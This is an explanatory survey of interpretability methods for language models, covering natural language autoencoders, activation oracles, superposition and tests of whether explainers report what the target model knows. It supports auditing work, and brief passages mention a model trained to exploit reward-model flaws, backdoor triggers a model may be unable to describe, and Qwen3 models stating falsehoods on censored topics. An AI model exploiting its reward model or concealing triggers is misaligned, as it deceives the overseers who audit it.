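All four were better oracles than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had only the question-and-answer training. But the version saved just after the warm start sometimes did better than the versions trained with reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether the benefit came from the round trip.

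Preparing the model with context prediction instead was often just as good and took less computation. But after two or three million examples, the resulting oracles ignored the question in one of the tests and tried to reproduce the preceding words. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle. This is weaker support than Bauer and colleagues hoped for, although a better mix of training data might change the result.

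### Describing the difference between two activations

Auditors often want to know what fine-tuning changed in a model. As Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracles, they can give an explainer the difference in activations:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

This difference is unlike the activations a verbalizer is trained on, because the subtraction removes whatever all of the model's activations have in common. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the NLAs released for four open models could still describe such differences.

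They started with word analogies in a single model. For "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy", the calculation is

h(France) + h(Rome) − h(Paris)

and the description of the result should mention Italy. When the researchers took the activations at the words themselves, the target word appeared in 80 to 87% of descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did. A verbalizer might get from "Rome" to "Italy" by association. The researchers therefore also looked only at analogies in which the activation for the third word never led to the target on its own. The target still appeared in 77 to 82% of descriptions, so the verbalizers did respond to the arithmetic.

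The NLAs also had to work on activations from fine-tuned models. After light fine-tuning, the FVE mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly, but it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for the Taboo versions of Llama 3.3 70B on prompts related to the game. The original NLA was unusable on a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then applied the method to the Taboo models, using neutral prompts that never mentioned the game. The descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the fixed text that opens every conversation, so an auditor could find the word without a clever prompt and before the model had written anything. Some successes are weaker evidence than others, because words like "book" appeared often in the descriptions for every model, whatever its secret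 word was.

A broader kind of fine-tuning was harder to describe. On three models fine-tuned on the same kinds of bad advice as in Karvonen and colleagues' audit, an AI agent using the NLA's descriptions scored 2.67 out of 5 on average. It scored 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The Activation Difference Lens needs no training and combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and direct changes to the model's activations.

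The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent mistook these recurring labels for the main finding. The warm start probably contributed to the emphasis on genre and format, since Claude's instructions had suggested describing genre and style, among other features.

Further training on differences helped one of the two models tested. The researchers continued the reinforcement learning on a mixture of analogies and six Taboo models, adding a bonus to the reward whenever a description contained the right word. On seven other Taboo models, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions seldom mentioned the other models' secret words, so the verbalizer had not simply learned to list likely candidates. For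 Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still missed the words it had almost never found before. The bonus also requires researchers to know the answer already, so it gives up the main advantage of the round trip.

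## Why can no readable explanation account for every neuron?

A complete record of a language model's weights and activations is an exact account of its answer, since anyone who has it can repeat the calculation, but people can't read it. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the open models with a released NLA, has 7.61 billion parameters according to Qwen, almost all of them weights. At 16 bits each, they fill about 15 gigabytes.

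A readable explanation has to be far shorter than the network it explains, and *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must have some error. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. This makes the result nearly true by definition, since a shorter exact explanation would be a shorter program. The error can still be tiny, and an explanation of one answer doesn't have to cover all the others.

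### How much fits into a paragraph

Each residual-stream activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, a size that the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives for a sister model with the same architecture. At 16 bits per number, that makes

3,584 × 16 = 57,344 bits

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A written explanation picks its tokens from a vocabulary of 151,643, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), so 150 tokens can carry at most

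150 × log₂ 151,643 ≈ 150 × 17.2 ≈ 2,600 bits

This is less than 5% of the activation's figure. Even 500 tokens, about the length of a Claude NLA's explanation, would reach only 15%.

Both figures overstate the useful information. The text would carry 2,600 bits only if every sequence of 150 tokens were equally likely, but almost all such sequences are gibberish. If a reader of ordinary English could narrow each next token to 16 equally likely candidates, each token would carry 4 bits and the whole explanation would carry 600 bits.

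The activation's 57,344 bits include rounding errors and numbers that are partly predictable from one another. The model also computes the activation from the prompt by a fixed procedure, so there can't be more distinct activations than prompts. For someone who has the model, the activation after a 100-token prompt therefore holds at most about 1,720 bits of information, which would fit into 150 tokens.

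The arithmetic shows that a paragraph can't list the activation's numbers, so a reconstructor with a high FVE has to supply most of them from what it learned in training. This doesn't prove that a paragraph must lose information. "Run the model on this prompt and stop at layer 20", followed by the prompt, could describe the activation exactly without explaining it.

### Half a million neurons per token

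The residual stream is only part of the computation. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 18,944 neurons in its feed-forward block:

28 × 18,944 = 530,432 neurons

Every neuron produces a value for every token. A list with a five-word label for each neuron would have about 2.7 million words and take roughly 177 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Readers couldn't simply skip the inactive neurons, because a neuron's output in this design is seldom exactly zero. To shorten the list, someone would have to decide which values are small enough to ignore, and the explanation would no longer be exact.

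In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. The harder problem is that even a complete list of explanations wouldn't describe the computation.

### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates some interference between features.

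Suppose two neurons, whose outputs can be negative, have to store three features. The network can space the features' directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results. If the text is only about France, the neurons output 1 and 0. The readings are 1 for France and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers the feature exactly.

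If the text is about both music and cooking, the neurons output −1 and 0, and each of those two features reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the outputs cancel to 0 and 0, and none of the features can be detected. The arrangement therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks trained to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

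In the table, a labeler who looked only at the strongest positive activity would call neuron 1 "France". That label misses the neuron's part in storing music and cooking. A fuller label could mention all three, but it still wouldn't include the rule for detecting music, which is −0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2. The computation depends on those multipliers, and a list of labels leaves them out even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

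Starting from features has the opposite drawback. Neuron 1's value is France − 0.5 × music − 0.5 × cooking, and in a large model a neuron's value could combine thousands of features. Someone who understood every feature might still be unable to explain briefly what one neuron was doing.

A neuron can have several meanings without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other causes, such as features that are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Two such features stored in two neurons at 45-degree angles would make both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

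Neurons may also be less tangled than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". When they kept about 200 neurons active and set the others to their average values, the model's preference for the right form stayed almost intact. Earlier comparisons had often used the feed-forward block's output, which mixes the neurons together. Circuits built from that output were about 100 times larger.

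An account of one simple behavior can therefore leave out nearly all the neurons and lose little. But this result only covers how many neurons matter for one grammatical choice, and other behaviors will depend on other neurons. It also doesn't show that each of the 200 has a short, accurate label.

### One layer and one position

A verbalizer usually reads a single activation. A 1,000-token conversation produces 28,000 residual-stream activations in Qwen2.5-7B, and describing each in 150 tokens would take 4.2 million tokens.

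A verbalizer that reads only one layer can miss the most important fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network produced explanations that explicitly mentioned flaws in the reward model. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned particular biases the model had learned. An auditor with only a later NLA could have seen these biases without learning that they were connected to flaws in the reward model.

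Reading every layer wouldn't fully solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that NLAs describe what an activation encodes at one point, but currently give no insight into how the model combines representations across layers or which algorithms it uses.

### Information the model doesn't use

A description can also be right about an activation but irrelevant to the network's answer, like the applicant's income in the loan example. An extreme case is a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs of social emotion from the standard analysis. The paper runs a similar test on BERT. It gives the model random weights, runs 300 film reviews through it, and trains a probe that tells positive reviews from negative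 ones better than chance.

The untrained network can't be using sentiment for anything. Its random calculations presumably preserve traces of the words in the review, and the probe learns which traces go with praise. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and counting only what the trained network adds. This removes some false discoveries, but training can leave information in the network that it never uses, so researchers still need to intervene on the network to test whether it uses what the probe finds.

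Interventions can mislead in the other direction, by picking out neurons that affect the answer but don't carry the information in question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model relied on them, but there was no sign that they stored the capitals.

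### What may not go into words

Some information may have no good description in English. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had discovered an important unknown chemical structure, people might not at first understand the feature that represented it. A reader commenting on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a neuron that becomes more active when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Entropy increases in both cases, but an observer who had never heard of entropy would conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

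In other cases, the verbalizer fails to describe something that could be put into words. A model with a backdoor behaves differently when its input contains a hidden trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that such a model might be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model might then miss it too. They call this concern speculative and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. That is limited reassurance, because an auditor might not notice what an explanation left out.

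### Several explanations for one behavior

Even among explanations that fit perfectly, there may be no single right one. Sometimes there are too few tests to tell them apart. If every applicant in the tests from the loan network's favored district also lives near a river, "approves by postcode" and "approves people near the river" fit equally well. The network can also have two separate routes to the right decision, so that an account of either route predicts every answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends limiting which explanations are allowed in the first case and using more targeted interventions in the second.

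In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or, equivalently, as "A without B, or B without A".

The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that gave the right answer every time on their own. They could assign logical steps to each circuit's neurons in 536 consistent ways on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

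These totals exaggerate the variety, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. But when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so a language model, which performs many tasks, might have fewer explanations for each task than its size suggests. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

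Later work found multiple circuits in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that perform perfectly on sentences like the one about Mary and John, though they share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

Circuits made of different parts can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialized. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits accounted for at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two separate rules, which makes the negative result more credible. *Explanation Multiplicity*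 (2026), however, varied reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable.

Yavuz tested how much of a circuit is necessary. When asked who killed the main character's father in *The Lion King*, the models answered "Scar". Yavuz then copied in the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, and the models favored "Simba". The swap changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 such cases across three small models. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that were each enough to change the preference, most often when the model had been unsure to begin with. The explanation "these 12 neurons produce the answer" would therefore be misleading in most of these cases, even though swapping all 12 did change the answer.

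Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a model. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. But the two explanations of the loan network give different predictions for an applicant who lives by the river in another district, even though their predictions match for every applicant so far.

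## Does the explanation report what the target model knows or what the explainer knows?

An explainer that finds only "Italy" in an activation can still answer "euro" when asked about the currency, because it is a language model with its own knowledge. The answer is correct, but it reveals nothing about the target model except what text that model was reading.

Privileged information is information that a model's internals hold but its input and output do not reveal. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explainers provide any.

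### Matching the explainers without activations

They started with six sets of questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate Patchscopes and LatentQA, on subjects such as currencies, athletes' sports and the constellations that stars belong to. The explainers received activations. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the original text and the question. Average accuracy was as follows:

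| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentQA decoder | All activations from one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary copy of the model | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The Patchscopes score is unstable. Running the same experiment in a different order on the hardware raised it from 0.38 to 0.49 on Llama, still below the baseline. The LatentQA decoder beat the baseline on some question sets, such as the one about athletes' sports on Llama, and scored below it on others.

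These results show that the questions are a poor test, because a model can answer them equally well without seeing the target's internals. It doesn't follow that the decoder ignored the activations, which were its only source of information about the text.

To test whether recovered text was enough to answer the questions, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from activations. Given all the activations from one layer, it reproduced the text almost word for word. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions using only these reconstructions, and its scores again averaged 0.64.

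Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on these reconstructions still matched Patchscopes on about half of the question sets. That comparison favors Patchscopes, which produces one output for each layer of the explainer and is counted as correct if any of them contains the right answer.

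### Giving the two models different knowledge

A better test requires facts that the target has learned and the explainer hasn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained target models on 500 synthetic biographies and interviews per person. They then gave each target only "My name is" and a name, and the explainer had to answer questions about that person from the target's activations.

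The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned them at random, and in the fantasy version they made up both the names and the facts. These are the results for the question about the person's country, with Llama as both target and explainer:

| Version | Example | LatentQA decoder | Ordinary model reading the text |
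| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled version shows that the 0.72 depended on names that revealed the answer, although the score alone would suggest a successful reading of the target. The zeros in the fantasy version are not due to missing knowledge in the target, which could complete sentences about these people with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.92, depending on the attribute.

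The researchers then scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled target against the original facts, which the target had never learned. Accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on countries and from 0.06 to 0.49 on music genres. If the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the decoder would usually have answered with the country his name suggests.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues conclude that the decoder answered from its own knowledge. But the target also started as an ordinary Llama model, so it probably still associated the name with Pakistan, and its activations may have carried that association. The decoder clearly missed what the target had learned about the person, but it is less clear which model's associations it reported instead.

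The reverse experiment avoids this ambiguity. The researchers taught the fantasy facts to the explainer and used a target that had never encountered them. A faithful explainer should have scored zero. The LatentQA decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. But when the answer was an invented food, even a guess had to come from the explainer, because the target had never seen the word.

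When both models had trained on the fantasy world, the decoder scored between 0.15 and 0.33 on people who were new to the explainer. On average, these scores were no better than its score on the target that knew nothing. The comparison is inexact because the explainer already knew the people in the other experiment.

Patchscopes has a similar weakness. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites research showing that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted activation. The wording of the question put to the explainer can also override that information. In one example, the target model's input was about a New Zealand coin. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked the LatentQA decoder about the currency and added that it must be the shekel, and the decoder answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

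These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and explainers with fairly narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues tested their more broadly trained activation oracles on invented people from a rebuilt version of the shuffled dataset, in which the names no longer revealed the answers. The oracles scored low, but they probably read some of what the target models had learned.

The oracles' successes in the Taboo audit are further evidence that oracles can convey privileged information, since neither the prompt nor the oracles' training revealed each target's secret word.

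### Topics censored in Chinese models

In those tests, the researchers had put the hidden knowledge into the target. Some Chinese models are a more natural case. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have learned the facts. An auditor would like an oracle to read this suppressed knowledge directly.

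*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* includes such a test, and an earlier post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the details. The researchers gave Qwen3 three prompts on censored subjects and asked an oracle whether the model was hiding information. They repeated the questions without giving the oracle any activations, and also put them to an ordinary copy of Qwen that could read the conversation. The table shows how often each one detected the censorship:

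| Subject | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen reading the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persecution of Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square in 1989 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghur detention camps | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Nine answers per method are too few to rank the methods. But the oracle that received no activations did at least as well on every subject, and it couldn't have been reading the target. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts as the target.

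The oracle without activations also revealed censored information more readily than the oracle with activations. The researchers suspect that oracle training partly undoes the model's censorship. This matters for choosing a baseline, because an oracle could outperform ordinary Qwen just by being less censored.

### When a model explains itself

If an explainer tends to answer from its own knowledge, one remedy might be to use an explainer with the same knowledge as the target. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea as the "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. In self-explanation, the explainer starts as a copy of the target and is trained while the target stays fixed.

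They trained explainers for three tasks:

- Labeling a feature. The explainer receives a direction in the target's activation space and describes the text that activates it. Existing labels from Neuronpedia serve as the right answers.
- Predicting the effect of a swap. The target reads a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from a sentence about Rome. The explainer predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
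- Predicting the effect of a hint. The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. The explainer predicts what the answer would be without the hint.

Copies of the target did best in every comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Target | Copy of the target | The other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature labels (similarity to the existing label, out of 100) | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 |
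| Swapped activations (% exactly right) | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Swapped activations (% exactly right) | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removed hint (% exactly right) | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removed hint (% exactly right) | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 |

The copies also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, the Llama explainer reached 71 to 89% of its final scores on the labeling tests, while Qwen reached 24 to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

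For feature labels, the advantage seems to come from having similar activations. The older Llama 3 8B, whose activations are very close to those of Llama 3.1 8B, explained that model as well as a copy of it did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored lower, at 63.9, but reached 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. An explainer doesn't have to be identical to its target, though, and other skills can matter more. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, a version trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 at explaining the original model, while a copy of the original scored 43.5.

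On the swap task, the advantage has little to do with reading activations. Li, Guo and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen that received the sentence and the location of the swap but not the new activation. It was exactly right 59.9% of the time:

gain from the activation = 64.0 − 59.9 = 4.1 percentage points

Even without the activation, this copy beat Llama, which scored 54.1% with the activation. The same holds with Llama as the target. The swap left the output unchanged in about half of the cases, so a copy could often be right by completing the sentence as the target would. In the hint task, the explainer gets no activations, and a copy can predict the target's answer by answering the question itself and ignoring the hint.

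Privileged access in this sense is a real advantage, but much of it comes from the explainer answering from its own knowledge, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues warn about. Those answers are often right because the target has the same knowledge. An auditor can't rely on this to find out what fine-tuning added to a model, because the original model doesn't have the new knowledge.

A copy of the target model isn't always the best explainer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that explainers from the target's own family are usually better at recovering specific facts, though their advantage is smaller for the general gist. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, however, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reconstruct the text behind activations from Llama 3.1 8B. A separate model then answered questions from the reconstruction and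 scored 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, which used Llama to explain its own activations.

Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because the model that scored the answers also supplied the training reward. More than a third of the reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases. The test covers only the input text, so it shows that another model can recover text well but not that it can find privileged information.

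The method makes the source of an answer easier to trace. The first model isn't given the question, and the second isn't given the activation or the original text. If "euro" appears in the answer but not in the reconstruction, the second model must have supplied it. The first model can still add unsupported details while reconstructing, so the reconstruction needs checking too.

### Controls for the source of an answer

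Researchers can separate the two sources by changing one and keeping the other fixed:

| Control | What the researchers do | What should happen if the explainer reads the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No activations | Ask the same question with the activations removed | Accuracy falls |
| Swapped activations | Keep the nearby words the same but use activations from a different internal state | The answer changes to fit the new state |
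| Mismatched knowledge | Give the target facts that the explainer lacks or that contradict what it knows | The answer follows the target |

Running the explainer without the target model's activations shows whether the activations contribute anything, but they might contribute only the input text. Comparing the explainer with an ordinary model that reads the text helps rule this out. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends the test without activations as a standard check, along with tasks that an oracle can't solve by recovering nearby words.

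The earlier post used swapped activations in its test with missing information. Qwen3 32B worked on problems, such as one about a swimming pool, with either all the necessary measurements or some missing. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", in its reasoning on the complete problems. They inserted these phrases into its reasoning on the incomplete ones and gave the oracle the activations over those words. The words were the same whether or not the model had enough information.

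The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of the 54 pairs. It reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems and 57% of those from incomplete ones, and it never identified what was missing. The activations at such neutral phrases may not have carried that information, but either way, the oracle's reports of missing information did not distinguish incomplete problems from complete ones.

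An explainer may also fail on mismatched knowledge because the target has learned a fact but its activations don't carry that fact when the target reads only a name. The targets that Karvonen and colleagues trained may be an example, since they had trouble with yes-or-no questions themselves. A probe can help show whether the activations contain the fact, but the rebuilt dataset had too few examples of each attribute to train one.

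Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest using naturally occurring mismatches, such as facts that only one model could know because its training data is more recent. One could also find inputs to which the target and the explainer respond differently, and check whether the target's activations change the explainer's answer.

Released oracles showed a clear case of privileged information when they detected an artificial shift in a model's activations. Researchers pushed the activations slightly toward the concept of a pirate, and the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea", although the model's reply about its day stayed almost the same. But an artificial push along a single direction is probably easier to detect than a belief the model formed by itself.

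## Why can a false explanation pass the reconstruction test?

An NLA's reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from the explanation. A good score shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, so its statements can still be false. Text unrelated to the activation should score badly, which seems to give some protection against an explainer that answers from its own knowledge.

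The reconstruction error measures only how closely the activation that the reconstructor builds from an explanation matches the original activation. If the reconstructor builds the same activation from a true explanation and a false one, both get the same score.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

In their main argument, Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two parts. The first identifies the activation by listing words that trigger it, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry". The second describes what the activation does, claiming that the model is trying to break bad news gently. If the list alone is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the claim won't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not change the score either. If the new wording does change the reconstruction, the score depends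 on how close the result is to the original activation, not on whether the claim is true.

They compare this to a police lineup. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out without establishing what he did on the night in question. An intervention would be more informative. If the activation makes the model soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter, which the claim about social class doesn't predict.

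The results in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* fit this argument. Denamganaï tested whether explanations from two released NLAs could help pick out the true account of a conversation. In one task, the false accounts described other conversations. In a harder one, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. Denamganaï reported the gain from reading the explanation:

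gain = (score − score with shuffled explanations) / (perfect score − score with shuffled explanations)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was between 58 and 74% when the false accounts described other conversations. On the harder task, where the false accounts were similar to the true one, a language model that read the explanations gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The task could be done, since the same language model gained 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The explanations identified the conversation fairly well but contained little that could help tell a true account of it from a similar false one.

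### How much a false claim costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help find false claims. They deleted individual claims from explanations by the Opus 4.6 NLA and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both patterns were noisy, so they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

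Šekrst and Geld argue that a measure of truth would not favor false claims that are close to the subject. In one of Anthropic's examples, the text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation referred to a historical source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. The reference is false, but it points the reconstructor toward Korean history.

The deletion test is still some evidence in favor of NLAs, because it indicates that the reward encourages true claims on average. But the reward does much less to discourage false claims that are close to the subject. This may be why confabulation (fluent claims that are false or unsupported) did not decline as Anthropic's NLAs trained. In the open models that Lek and colleagues studied, it rose as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's test also covered only claims about the input text, so it doesn't show how claims about the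 model's reasoning affect reconstruction.

### Starting from false statements

The experiment with a deliberately bad warm start, which Denamganaï cites, shows how false an explanation can be and still pass the reconstruction test. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. For a normal run, Claude summarized the training texts. For another, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to each text but entirely false. When a text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

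After training, the researchers had Claude split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judge each one, with partial credit for claims that were partly right:

| Measure | Normal warm start | False warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

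In this research, a "plausible" claim is one that is correct about the text, not one that sounds convincing. By that standard, 99.3% of the claims from the NLA with the false warm start were untrue, yet its FVE was only 0.02 lower than the normal NLA's. In the normal run, reinforcement learning raised the FVE but cut the share of true claims by almost two thirds.

Training removed some kinds of bad text. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence during the warm start but stopped within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the whole summary, only 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 rounds, and 0.6% did after 200.

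The likely reason is that explanations were limited to 150 tokens. A sentence that is the same for every activation uses some of those tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement can help if it varies with the activation. If the verbalizer mentioned Portuguese fishing villages whenever a text was about arpilleras, the reconstructor could learn that the villages meant arpilleras. The reward therefore favors informative text, whether or not it is true.

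The text can score well without being a description. In a quick follow-up experiment, the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the input text. It mostly wrote loose imitations instead, but its FVE still reached 0.67. Given a passage by Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote about friendship, but in a similar old-fashioned style, and it repeated the passage's closing words, "it will be better for".

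These results come from one fairly small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. NLAs for larger models make true claims more often, so the percentages may not carry over. But the objective itself allows a high score with almost no true claims, and one clear case is enough to show this.

### Why the last paragraph matters most

Even when Claude invented everything else, it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. This bit of true information may account for much of the score. The post *some observations about nla explanations* examines the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 randomly chosen tokens, half from chats. Almost all of the explanations read for the post had three parts: a sentence about the kind of document, one that quoted and explained the surrounding words, and one about the current token.

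The author then deleted paragraphs from the explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Deleting the first two together raised the error only a little, while deleting the last one raised it much more.

The format probably comes from the warm start, for which Anthropic instructed Claude to end each summary with a description of the very end of the text. The last paragraph matters so much because the current token often reveals a lot about the activation. A model that has just read "rhythmic" is probably representing something about rhythm, whatever the document is about. A space or a comma appears in so many contexts that it reveals much less, and the post reports that activations at such tokens were harder to reconstruct.

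Another experiment supports this. The researchers who tested the false warm start also trained an NLA that began with only the last paragraph of each summary, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. But an auditor can already see the current token and is more interested in the rest of the explanation, where errors affect the score less.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on specific claims. The audit used the NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B and 1,517 claims from its explanations of web text. For each claim, a language model rewrote the explanation so that only this claim changed. The reconstructor then processed both versions:

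drop = score of the original − score with one claim changed

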